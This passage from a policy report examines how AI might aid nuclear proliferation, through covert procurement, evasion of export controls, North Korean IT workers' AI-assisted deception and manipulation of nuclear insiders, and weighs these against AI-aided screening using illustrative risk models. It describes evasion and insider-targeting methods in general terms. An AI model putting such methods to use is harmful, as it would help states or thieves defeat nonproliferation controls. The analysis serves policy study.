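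Allison and Herzog want governments to extend the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, to open-weight models that a state could adapt for proliferation. This might slow the release of future models, but governments couldn't recall the ones people have already downloaded. China doesn't belong to the arrangement, and Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. It would also be hard to write a rule that covered models that could help manage a weapons program but not models that could help manage any other large project.

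To run a large model privately, a state needs expensive chips, a steady electricity supply and maintenance technicians. Other governments might tamper with the software before it arrived or break into it afterwards, and a regime with few experts would have trouble noticing. Montgomery notes that foreign knowledge of Iran's centrifuges helped others sabotage them, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. Iraq in the late 1980s, with its scientists and foreign purchases, could probably have coped with these demands if the technology had existed. Libya, which left laboratory equipment unopened because it didn't trust its own electricity supply, would have struggled to keep the computers running.

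## Could AI help a state hide its purchases?

AI could probably speed up the office work behind covert procurement, and criminals already use it to deceive banks and employers. But the published cases involve stolen money and false job applications, not nuclear equipment. A mistake would also do far more harm to a secret weapons program than to a fraudster, so AI's success in fraud is weak evidence that it would help a state buy nuclear equipment in secret.

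### How export controls work

When a company abroad orders a precision machine tool, the exporter first checks whether its government's control list covers it. Most supplier states base their nuclear lists on those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If the tool is listed, the exporter must apply for a licence, and officials ask who will use the tool, for what, and whether the buyer might pass it on. The buyer usually signs a statement about how the tool will be used, and officials may visit later to check that it is where it should be. In many countries, officials can also require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect it is going to a weapons program.

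Governments also share intelligence about suspicious buyers and publish some of the names. The US Commerce Department, for example, lists foreign companies that American firms may not supply with certain goods without a licence. Banks check the payments, because UN sanctions require countries to freeze the assets of named people and companies linked to North Korea's weapons programs.

Hiding purchases depends largely on documents. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, points out that officials and banks often have no practical way to inspect the goods or to ask whoever issued a document to confirm it. Enforcement is also uneven, for reasons unrelated to AI. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of weapons programs. In a review of its members and partners, FATF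 (2025) reported that only 16 percent of the countries assessed were effective at applying UN financial sanctions on proliferation.

### What the Khan network achieved

A.Q. Khan, who stole Urenco's centrifuge plans, also built the best-documented covert procurement network. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) traces it to the 1970s, when Pakistan's industry was too weak to build centrifuges without foreign goods and experts. Khan later used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology. Iran became the first major customer in 1987, and by the late 1990s the network could offer enrichment equipment and a weapon design.

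Libya placed the largest order, for 10,000 centrifuges. Each had roughly 100 different components, so the network had to make or buy about a million parts. A factory in Malaysia made many of them, and the network shipped them through Dubai. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) reports that in October 2003 American and Italian authorities took five containers of centrifuge parts off a German ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto. Libya renounced its weapons programs two months later, and Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004.

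By then the network had been buying nuclear goods for nearly three decades and selling them for sixteen years. Better forgeries would have made little difference to how long it lasted, because Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s and eventually had informants inside the network. Albright and Hinderstein say American efforts to limit Khan's activities failed partly because American and Pakistani priorities conflicted and partly because the United States had an incomplete picture of the network. When American officials did complain, Pakistan usually denied everything. It also feared that a crackdown would disrupt its own weapons program, since Khan controlled the part that made the uranium.

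Khan's customers didn't always get good value. Some of the used equipment was so poor that he had to send replacements. When the CIA told the Libyans it believed Khan had charged them $100 million, they replied that they had thought the price was $200 million. Much of what Libya bought barely left its packing crates. Iran did better, and Albright and Hinderstein think that even a few drawings and components let it skip many difficult research steps. Iran went on to develop at least ten centrifuge models, with help from its own covert buyers.

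### Why AI might help here first

A purchasing agent searches for suppliers, compares specifications, writes enquiries, fills in forms and keeps track of orders. Today's models do all of this well, and a state doesn't need a workshop or centrifuge engineers to benefit. AI could therefore help with procurement sooner than with enrichment, where someone has to test the advice on a machine.

Arnold, who investigated North Korea's sanctions violations for the UN from 2019 to 2021, adds that evasion networks have too few people to manage their own paperwork, and that paperwork errors often expose them. Iranian agents, for instance, used to send dozens of enquiries to Western manufacturers under false pretences. Software could do much of that writing and would make fewer clerical mistakes.

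Bajema and Zarka offer some support. They say little about nuclear weapons beyond that AI can aid covert sourcing, but for chemical weapons they count acquisition among the stages where AI is most valuable. Their chemical weapons experts thought generative AI especially useful for finding information and for deception, though made-up answers would limit its usefulness. The desk work is similar for both kinds of weapon, but a buyer of chemicals can pass as an ordinary industrial customer far more easily than a buyer of specialised nuclear equipment can.

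AI might also reduce the number of people who know about a program. If a model does the work of ten clerks, ten fewer people could reveal the program. This is a stronger reason for concern than faster form-filling, because informants did much to bring down Khan's network, the best-known one. But people still have to make, pack, ship and receive the goods, and some of them could become informants.

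Arnold is inconsistent about how much AI will change evasion. The paper says that evaders will still need middlemen and opaque companies, and that AI mainly lets them work faster and on a larger scale, but elsewhere it calls AI-driven evasion "a fundamental change" that threatens to overwhelm enforcement. The evidence fits the modest description better. Arnold relied mainly on interviews, official reports and published literature, and the predictions assume that AI use will keep growing.

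Paperwork is also only part of the problem. Iraq was good at buying equipment but struggled to run it, and Libya hardly tried to run what it bought. A state that buys equipment twice as fast may only accumulate unused equipment sooner.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea is the clearest case of a state under nuclear sanctions using AI to deceive. In 2017 the UN Security Council told all countries to send North Korean labourers home by the end of 2019, and during the pandemic North Korea almost completely closed its borders. To replace the lost income, it deployed thousands of IT workers, mostly in China, Russia and Southeast Asia, who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. According to US government guidance from 2022, one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year. An American court has since sent a US citizen to prison for helping such workers get jobs at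 309 companies.

At first, these workers relied on false papers and human helpers. Arnold reports that as employers grew more careful, the workers began using generative AI to write applications, invent online personas and disguise their faces in live video interviews.

This resembles nuclear procurement in that a state under sanctions uses a false identity to win the trust of a Western company, which may check little more than some documents and a video call. But the workers are selling labour, so they need no export licence and send nothing through customs. The scheme also makes money even if 99 of 100 applications fail, whereas a buyer of controlled equipment would leave a clue with each failed attempt. The case also doesn't show how much AI helps, because the workers were getting jobs before they used it and Arnold gives no figure for how much more often they succeed with it.

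Other official evidence is thin. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) describes many evasion schemes that governments had uncovered, but calls the evidence on AI "too nascent to draw conclusions". Six months later, FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* presented cases of criminals misusing AI. All were frauds, such as a video call in which deepfaked executives persuaded a finance chief to transfer $25 million. FATF also outlines scenarios for AI-assisted sanctions evasion. It says that several of the report's scenarios are drawn from real cases, but doesn't identify which ones. The lack of a known nuclear case is only mildly reassuring, because a successful purchase would stay secret.

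AI may do more for North Korea by bringing in money than by hiding purchases. UN experts investigated 58 cyberattacks that North Korea is suspected of carrying out on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion in all. In February 2025, North Korea stole another $1.5 billion from the exchange ByBit. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, so this income enlarges its arsenal rather than creating a new nuclear state.

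That would change if North Korea became a seller. RUSI suggests that North Korea could pose a threat like Khan's by using its buying networks for exports, as he did. It has already supplied Syria with a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 before it was finished. A customer of such a network would benefit from North Korea's experience with false identities without having to learn the methods itself.

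### Making parts instead of buying them

Some people also claim that a state could use 3D printers and automated machine tools to make parts it now has to buy. Allison and Herzog write that AI combined with 3D printing may allow states to make parts for producing nuclear material, "subverting strategic trade controls". Design files are also easier to move across borders than physical parts. According to *Why nuclear export controls must keep pace with emerging technologies*, an article from the Pakistani think tank CISS, export controls focus on the movement of physical goods and leave gaps for digital knowledge.

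Khan's network had already tried making parts instead of buying them. Besides using the factory in Malaysia, it agreed to equip a workshop in Libya that could make more centrifuges. The workshop needed machine tools and furnaces, most of which came from Europe. The Malaysian parts still had to travel by sea, and the authorities intercepted them on the way. Pakistan still depended on foreign spare parts, special materials and instruments in 2006, about three decades after its program began. A 3D printer would likewise replace some purchases with others, including the printer itself, suitable metal powder, and equipment to finish and test the parts.

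Printed metal can also contain small flaws that don't matter in a bracket but could destroy a part under heavy stress. AI may help an operator notice such flaws during printing, but somebody still has to test the finished part. Bajema and Zarka's experts expected printing to help most with less specialised components, but these are often the ones a state can buy with the least suspicion, so printing them would hide little.

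Montgomery is sceptical about new technologies, including 3D printing. The claim that printing could help a state hide its purchases is plausible for a state that already has good engineers and materials and only needs to avoid a few conspicuous orders. It is much less plausible for a beginner, who would have to master an unfamiliar way of making parts as well as the centrifuge.

### AI on the screening side

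Analysts can use AI to look for the same purchases. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year project with C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. The two organisations applied machine learning to public trade records and found twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work had. Automating data preparation could also save analysts hundreds of hours. In one set of more than four million records, the software produced 50 new leads.

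Leads still need to be checked, and a longer list is useful only if enough of them turn out to be real. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the suspects to an export control list. This is better evidence than the number of leads, because it means officials outside the project found the case against those suspects convincing.

Even so, this success may not carry over to a new program. Six of the ten names came from a 2019 exercise that mapped Pakistan's nuclear buyers, according to Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*. C4ADS began that exercise with 55 names that the American and Japanese governments had already identified. It is sensible to look for new buyers through their connections to known ones, but a state starting its first program may have none. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who didn't work on the project,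 said it showed that machine learning was useful in "certain limited cases".

Arnold cites an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, in which AI was 26 percent better at spotting previously unseen criminal behaviour in retail payments. Without the starting rate, it is hard to judge this improvement, which could mean catching 63 cases in 100 instead of 50, or 12.6 instead of 10. Payments for industrial equipment also look quite different from retail payments. In a case closer to procurement, FATF describes a bank whose AI system compared a company's photographs of its premises with an earlier forgery and helped show that the business was probably fictitious.

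Screeners face constraints that evaders don't. Privacy laws can prevent a bank in Singapore from training its software on payments in London, and banks hesitate to use a model whose decisions they can't explain to regulators. Allison and Herzog say that promising tools may sit unused for years while agencies deal with concerns about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and validation, and that big improvements in detection have usually followed a crisis. The exposure of Khan's network, for example, led to new ways of combining trade and shipping data. Cryptocurrency is a discouraging precedent, since North Korea was using it by 2016 and, according to Arnold, serious enforcement took several years to catch up.

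### Which side gains more?

Evaders may well adopt AI faster, but a secret program has to hide every purchase. Suppose, for illustration, that a program makes 100 sensitive purchases and that each has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that all 100 stay hidden is 0.98 to the 100th power, or about 13 percent. The table shows how that chance changes if AI halves the buyer's risk on each purchase, if AI improves screening by 26 percent, or if the state makes half of the parts itself.

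| Situation | Risk per purchase | Purchases | Chance that all stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 2% | 100 | 13% |
| Only the buyer gains | 1% | 100 | 37% |
| Only the screeners gain | 2.52% | 100 | 8% |
| Both gain | 1.26% | 100 | 28% |
| The state makes half of the parts | 2% | 50 | 36% |

With these invented numbers, AI could nearly triple a program's chance of staying hidden, but the program would still be more likely than not to be found. The increase should worry a government that relies on catching proliferators, though a ruler deciding whether to start a program might still find the odds poor.

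The calculation assumes that the purchases are independent, but real ones aren't. If a forgery fools every screener for the same reason, the hundredth purchase may be almost as safe as the first. But one exposed company can lead investigators to everything else it bought. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether governments and banks compare what they know. The privacy and secrecy rules that limit their software also make it harder for them to do so.

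AI can also create fake sellers. In 1990 an intermediary claiming to represent Khan offered Iraq help with enrichment and a bomb design. Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they said never came. If AI makes it easy for intelligence agencies to invent convincing suppliers, a secret buyer will have more reason to distrust real ones, and checking them takes time and human contacts.

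Searching old trade records can identify a buyer after the goods have arrived, but refusing a licence or stopping a ship keeps the goods out of the program. AI would therefore help a proliferator a great deal if it delayed exposure until the last essential part was in the country. Libya's large order of centrifuge parts began to arrive in December 2002, and the authorities stopped the ship BBC China ten months later. When the program ended in December 2003, Libya still didn't have all the parts for a single centrifuge of the new type.

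## Could AI help thieves obtain weapons-usable material?

AI could help thieves find and deceive the people who look after weapons-usable material, but it would do much less to help them carry the material away. There is no public case of AI being used in a theft of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. The possibility still matters for the mainstream ranking, because a terrorist group with stolen material would not have to produce its own, and the difficulty of production is why most assessments rate the nuclear risk as low. The group would still need a working device.

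People who worry about this argue that some sites guard their material poorly, and that AI could help outsiders learn the secrets and reach the staff that protection depends on. They also argue that a better chance of obtaining material would noticeably raise the chance that a whole plot succeeds.

### How much material there is to steal

The world had about 1,810 tonnes of weapons-usable material at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that 22 countries have such stocks.

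| Tonnes, start of 2025 | HEU | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Total | 1,240 | 570 |

States without nuclear weapons have only about 4 tonnes of the HEU and own 47 tonnes of the plutonium, nearly all of it Japan's. International inspectors monitor all of this material, but most of the world's HEU is under no international monitoring. These safeguards are meant to catch a government that diverts its own material. Inspectors may discover a theft when they count the material, but each country is responsible for preventing theft.

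The total tonnage is a poor guide to the risk of theft. Bunn (2006) points out in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* that a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than a site with enough for ten, because thieves need only enough for one. The risk depends more on how many sites and shipments there are, how many people have access, and how bad security is at the worst site. Four tonnes at civil sites could therefore pose a greater risk of theft than hundreds of tonnes in military stores.

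The stocks are unlikely to shrink soon. In May 2025, the United States ended its program to dilute and bury surplus plutonium. It has offered the plutonium to industry instead, and Russia left the two countries' joint disposal agreement in October 2025. If companies accept the offer, they will need new storage sites and shipments, any of which could be poorly secured.

### What traffickers have had

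The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material has escaped official control. It listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Of these, 359 were confirmed or likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use, 3,147 probably were not, and the intent behind the other 1,120 was unclear. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents.

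Most of these incidents did not involve material that could be used in a nuclear bomb. Feder (2026) reports in *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* that only 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind. That category includes uranium that would have to be enriched before it could be used in a weapon. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry, medicine or laboratories. A criminal could use a strong source to contaminate a street, but a material such as cobalt-60 cannot produce a nuclear explosion in any quantity.

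This also affects how we should interpret a figure that received much attention in 2026. About 55 percent of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database happened during transport, and in most of those transport cases nobody has recovered the material. These cases are a good reason to improve the security of delivery vans carrying medical and industrial sources, but we can infer little from them about plutonium shipments, which are rare and much more heavily guarded.

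The figures for weapons-usable material are far smaller. IAEA (2019) counted 12 cases involving HEU and two involving plutonium among those linked to trafficking or malicious use between 1993 and 2018, not counting a few small plutonium-based neutron sources. Most seizures of weapons-usable material have involved grams, far too little for a bomb, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. IAEA (2025) counted three incidents in 2024 with a likely link to trafficking or malicious use. None involved plutonium or HEU, and the authorities seized all the material, according to a Japanese summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

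The database relies on voluntary reports from states, and it can't include thefts that nobody has noticed. Bunn found that none of the known cases of stolen HEU or plutonium seemed to involve a real buyer, but added that thieves with good connections may be the ones who don't get caught. Most traffickers are opportunists with little skill or money, though Feder reports that a few cases in the past decade looked better organised. AI might help an amateur thief who can't find a buyer, but such thieves are also the most likely to end up negotiating with an undercover police officer.

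### Two break-ins

In November 2007 two groups of armed men broke into Pelindaba, a South African nuclear research centre that stored hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Terrorism*, one group fired on the security force, which reportedly fled, and no guards confronted the other group during its 45 minutes inside the perimeter. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concludes lessons of Pelindaba break-in* reports that four of the men knew about the site's security beforehand. They shot a staff member at the emergency control centre, but employees fought back and called for help, and both groups escaped.

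The intruders left without any uranium. World Nuclear News reports that they stole a computer from an office, while Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba* says they took only a victim's mobile phone, which they soon threw away. Visiting IAEA experts found "no evidence" that the intruders had threatened the site's sensitive nuclear areas. Some officials doubt that the men were looking for uranium, although a secret South African report apparently suggests they were, according to Institute for Security Studies' *Why is Pretoria so jealously guarding its fissile material?*. The guards failed in either case, but the men's motive affects how much the case shows about nuclear thieves.

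Security also failed at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States keeps most of its HEU, even though it had better equipment than Pelindaba. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists got as far as the storage building. They sang and chanted there for 20 minutes before a single guard came to investigate, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the American watchdog group POGO. Alarms had gone off, but staff were used to false ones and ignored them. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "multiple system failures", including "troubling displays of ineptitude" in responding to alarms and a failure to maintain critical equipment. The activists were protesting against nuclear weapons and did not try to take uranium.

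Neither group had help from AI. Where security is this bad, AI can't improve an intruder's chances much, because the intruder may get in anyway. AI could make more difference by helping a group learn which sites are weak, or by weakening security at a site that would otherwise have stopped the group.

### What AI could add

#### Reconnaissance

Bunn suggests terrorists may have held back from attacking nuclear sites partly because they don't know which ones have weapons-usable material or how well protected it is. AI is good at collecting scattered public information, and NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) cites this ability as one reason sites must protect sensitive information better. But the facts a thief would most want are often not public. Before the break-in at Y-12, outsiders had no obvious way to learn that its staff were ignoring alarms.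 Bunn also notes that measures against dishonest employees are especially hard to observe from outside.

#### Deception and pressure on staff

According to NTI, nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known involved at least one insider. Insiders already have permission to be there, know the weak points and can wait for a good moment. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium and was never identified. Investigators discovered that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left the country to fight for terrorist groups in Syria.

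Shaw and colleagues argue that AI makes nuclear staff easier to find and manipulate. Phones, apps and social media generate personal data, some of which companies sell. Software can use this data to identify people with nuclear responsibilities and guess at their weaknesses. An attacker could then send each of them a tailored message or befriend them under a false identity. Shaw and colleagues consider traditional defences, such as background checks, poorly suited to this threat because those defences are based on the assumption that a person's vulnerability doesn't depend on what an enemy does.

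They write that after seeing as few as 500 of a person's actions on social media, a computer model can predict that person's behaviour better than their spouse can. But the 2015 research they cite was about judging personality. Knowing that a technician is anxious or sociable isn't enough to predict that they would steal plutonium.

Their study is also mainly about the forces that operate nuclear weapons, where the attacker's task is easier. One interviewee imagined attacks that would reduce a country's ability to retaliate by 10 percent or more, and it hardly matters which staff such an attack distracts or confuses. A thief, however, needs somebody with access to the material who will keep a secret for months and then commit a serious crime. Mass messaging is a bad way to find that person. If 999 employees received a suspicious approach and each had a 1 in 100 chance of reporting it, the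 chance that nobody reported it would be about 1 in 23,000.

A patient approach to a few people would be harder to notice, and AI could reduce the work involved. Criminals have tried to recruit insiders without AI, though. Bunn describes a 2003 Russian trial which revealed that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium. None of the confirmed successful thefts that Bunn reviewed seems to have started with terrorists, so reaching the right person and gaining their trust may be harder than writing a persuasive message.

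#### Cyberattack

AI's ability to attack computers is the best documented of the three, as OpenAI's findings about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face show. Nuclear sites are plausible targets. NTI cites a 2019 cyberattack on India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant. VCDNP (2026), which draws on a workshop with 20 technical experts and regulators, warns that sites become more vulnerable as they install more connected devices and AI systems.

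Even an attacker who controlled every computer at a nuclear site would still need someone to carry the material out of the store, past guards and locks that may not depend on the network. Hacking the network could help that person if it exposed confidential plans or let the attacker falsify the records that would reveal a loss. The IAEA already advises states to protect their accounting systems against such tampering. A physical count would also expose a false record, because people compare the record with the material actually in the store.

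Cyberattacks are therefore better suited to spying and sabotage than to theft. They make theft more likely mainly when they help an insider, so the insider is again the most important part of the problem.

### What one easier step does to the whole risk

Bunn's 2006 model treats nuclear terrorism as a series of steps, so a reader can change one step and see how the total risk changes. His numerical example assumes two terrorist groups capable of a serious plot. Each has a 30 percent chance of trying to get a weapon or material in any year, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt can take one of four routes.

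| Route | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by or with insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

So an attempt has a 20 percent chance of getting the material. If it succeeds, the group has a 40 percent chance of turning the material into a working weapon, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering and exploding it. Multiplying the steps gives 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, so about one attempt in 18 ends in a nuclear explosion. With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4 percent a year, which comes to 29 percent over ten years. The printed calculation has 0.5 instead of 0.05 for the state route, but this must be a misprint, because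 only 0.05 gives Bunn's answer.

Nobody knows how much AI would change any of these numbers. The next table is an illustration in which AI doubles one of them and doesn't change the rest.

| Change | Chance that one attempt ends in an explosion | Chance of an explosion within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 29% |
| Outsider theft works twice as often | 6.7% | 34% |
| Insider theft works twice as often | 8.1% | 40% |
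| Groups make twice as many attempts | 5.6% | 50% |

Doubling the success rate of insider theft less than doubles the total risk, because groups often choose other routes. It still raises the risk more than doubling the success rate of outsider theft, because Bunn assumes that groups choose insiders more often and succeed more often with them. More attempts would raise the risk most. Bunn thinks that groups are more likely to try if they expect to succeed, so AI could increase the danger by persuading terrorists that theft had become easier, even if it hadn't. More failed attempts would also give the police more chances to catch the people involved, which the model doesn't account for.

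The starting figures are probably too high. Bunn offers them only as "one plausible estimate." Known attempts to get material suggest that each group has a 10 to 20 percent chance of trying in a given year, not 30 percent, unless many attempts have gone unnoticed. That would lower the ten-year risk to between 11 and 21 percent. He also concedes that a 20 percent success rate on the black market may be too high, because so many sellers have been frauds. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called the calculation plausible but would have put the probability ten times lower because the material is so hard to get.

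No terrorist has exploded a nuclear weapon in the two decades since Bunn published the model. That is only weak evidence against his estimate, because a yearly risk of 3.4 percent would still leave a 50 percent chance of 20 years without an attack. At a tenth of that risk, the chance would be about 93 percent, so this record is roughly twice as likely under the lower estimate.

If the lower estimate is right, the ten-year risk is about 3.3 percent, and doubling the success rate of insider theft would raise it to about 4.8 percent. The risk grows by almost half, as it does at first with Bunn's own numbers, but the increase is 1.5 percentage points instead of 11. People who agree about what AI can do may therefore disagree about how much it matters, because they started with different estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism.

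### Mueller's many barriers

The political scientist John Mueller thinks even the lower estimate is far too high. In *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008), he argues that terrorists' chance of success is "vanishingly small" because they must overcome a long series of independent barriers, including getting the uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping the plot secret. A paper by Kwok on Mueller's work describes a 20-step version of this argument, drawn from the analyst Michael Levi, in which failure at any step ends the plot. If each step had an even chance of success, about one plot in a million would succeed.

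This is a serious objection to Bunn's example, which treats all the work after the theft as two steps with a combined 28 percent chance of success. But the objection's result depends heavily on the odds of each of its steps. If each had a 90 percent chance, 12 percent of plots would succeed. The steps also aren't fully independent, because a group with the money, patience and discipline to bribe an insider is more likely than most to manage the later ones. And a group that fails at some steps can try again.

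Mueller's argument is harder to use to dismiss AI than it is to use against the overall risk, because the more barriers a plot faces, the more its chance of success could change with a tool that helps a little with many of them. Suppose that a general-purpose assistant improved the odds of every step by a tenth, from 50 to 55 percent. The chance of the whole plot succeeding would rise almost sevenfold, because the small gains multiply. It would still be only about 1 in 156,000, so Mueller could reasonably remain unworried. AI also can't help with every step, since many of them involve moving things or trusting people. If it helped by the same amount with five of the 20 steps, the overall chance would rise by about 60 percent.

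Mueller also disputes the scale of the damage. His *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, estimates that the blast of a Hiroshima-sized bomb would destroy about 1 percent of New York's area. Fire and fallout could extend the damage. Bunn's figure of $4 trillion for the cost of an attack includes some of the worldwide economic and political effects, which don't depend much on the area of the blast. Even at a 1 percent chance of an attack per decade, the expected loss would be $4 billion a year, enough to justify a good deal of spending on locks and guards.

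### AI on the guards' side

AI can also help sites notice a dishonest employee. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), from the American national laboratory PNNL, describes systems that could watch around the clock and find patterns across several sources of data that people might miss. It adds that this is difficult because there are few real cases to learn from and insiders change their behaviour to avoid detection.

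False alarms are also a problem because theft is rare. At a site with 2,000 employees, one of whom is planning a theft, software that catches 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 20 innocent people and probably the thief. A security office could investigate 21 people once, but if the software produced 20 new false alarms every day, the staff might soon stop taking them seriously, as the guards at Y-12 did. A better use of AI might be to filter out false alarms from a site's existing systems, so that guards have reason to take the rest seriously.

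Shaw and colleagues report a more unusual idea from Shirley Ann Jackson, a former university president. Governments could plant fictitious employees in commercial data. If someone approached one of these decoys, governments would be warned that somebody was targeting the real staff. This would work best against the automated mass approaches that AI makes easy, and much less well against a colleague's friend who asks for a favour in person.

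Many of the improvements NTI recommends involve little or no AI. The IAEA's main recommendations on protecting nuclear material date from 2011, and the agency is now revising them. NTI wants the new version to call for dedicated programs against insider threats, continuous review of new dangers, and computer security in every part of a site's protection. It also wants more countries to invite foreign experts to check their security. Only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities have asked the IAEA for such a visit in the past five years.

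Bunn's model suggests that better ordinary security could cut the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 percent. He assumes that it would halve the success rate of both kinds of theft, cut the success rate of black-market purchases by 40 percent and discourage a fifth of attempts. If AI later doubled the success rate of insider theft, the risk would rise to about 19 percent, still well below the original 29 percent.

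Removing the material altogether protects against all thieves, whether or not they use AI. More than 20 countries have promised not to use HEU in new civil facilities and to convert or close existing HEU reactors as soon as they can. Two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since got rid of all their HEU. South Africa turned down an American offer to exchange the uranium at Pelindaba for $5 million worth of low-enriched uranium.

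## Is new nuclear building bringing more states closer to a bomb?

New reactors bring few states much closer to a bomb, because most countries that build them buy the fuel abroad. A national enrichment plant would bring a state closer. In 2026 the United States signed a deal that could lead to one in Saudi Arabia, and it has promised to support one in South Korea. AI's demand for electricity explains little of either decision.

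The argument connecting AI to this danger is that AI raises demand for electricity, which supports new reactors. The reactors need fuel, so more countries want to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel themselves, which raises their fuel-cycle latency. Some of them may later build weapons.

*AI and Nuclear Proliferation*, an opinion article in CounterPunch, makes a version of this argument that doesn't depend on all of these links. It argues that excitement about AI gives governments "the perfect cover" for building enrichment and reprocessing plants. A government could use that excuse even if its data centres needed no nuclear power, but the article doesn't name a government that has done so.

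### From data centres to reactors

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body separate from the IAEA, estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's consumption. That figure includes ordinary computing as well as AI. The agency expected data centres' use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, but to account for only about a tenth of the growth in world demand over that period. The IEA expects global electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*.

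Most of the reactors now under construction have origins other than AI. In early 2025 the IEA counted 63 of them worldwide, and nearly all those started since 2017 had Chinese or Russian designs. Bangladesh began building its first power reactor in 2017, and Egypt followed in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In December 2023 more than 20 countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 to limit climate change. Many of them also wanted to import less gas after Russia invaded Ukraine.

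A government can have all of these motives at once, so the build-out is hard to divide exactly between them. But if data centres cause a tenth of the growth in demand, and most current projects predate the AI boom, then AI's share of current construction is probably less than a tenth. Its share of reactors ordered for the 2030s could be larger.

AI's effect on nuclear building is greatest in the United States, where the IEA expected data centres to cause nearly half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of a reactor that its owner is restarting at Three Mile Island, and Google and Amazon have backed two developers of new reactor designs, Kairos Power and X-energy. The United States has had the bomb since 1945, so these projects don't bring it closer to one, but they could affect proliferation elsewhere if the developers export their designs or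 if the fuel comes from new enrichment plants abroad.

AI could also make reactors cheaper. CounterPunch reports that the US Department of Energy wants to use AI to design, license and build reactors at least twice as fast, and to run them for less than half the current cost. These are only targets, and nuclear projects have often missed theirs. If the department met them, more countries could afford a reactor, whatever they wanted the electricity for.

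### Reactors and enrichment plants

A country that imports reactor fuel receives finished assemblies of low-enriched uranium. To get weapons-usable material, it would have to enrich the uranium much further or extract plutonium from the spent fuel, and it has no plant to do either. Inspectors can count the assemblies, and the supplier can stop deliveries. The country still gains nuclear engineers, experience and a stock of spent fuel, which bring it slightly closer to being able to build a bomb.

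A national enrichment plant raises latency much more. According to NTI's *Nuclear 101*, "only legal prohibitions", and no technical barriers, stop a country with such a plant from enriching uranium to weapons level. Enriching uranium to reactor level also takes most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. A plant big enough to supply power reactors is far bigger than a small weapons program needs.

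Iran has both a power reactor and enrichment plants. The reactor, at Bushehr, uses Russian fuel, and the Stimson Center's *Disruption and the Nuclear Industry* lists Iran among the countries keeping their Russian fuel contracts. Iran's enrichment plants, which the reactor didn't need, brought the country within a week of having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and the reactor contributed little to that.

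### Does demand for fuel spread enrichment?

So far, demand for fuel has mostly led existing suppliers to expand. Four companies hold more than 99 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and one of them, a Russian company, holds about 40 percent, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO. Urenco has expanded capacity at its New Mexico plant by 15 percent and plans to double capacity at its Dutch plant by 2030. The French company Orano plans a plant in Tennessee. The US government has awarded $2.7 billion to expand domestic enrichment. An American official put the total investment at about $3 billion and said it was also meant to supply reactors abroad, according to *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park, 2026).

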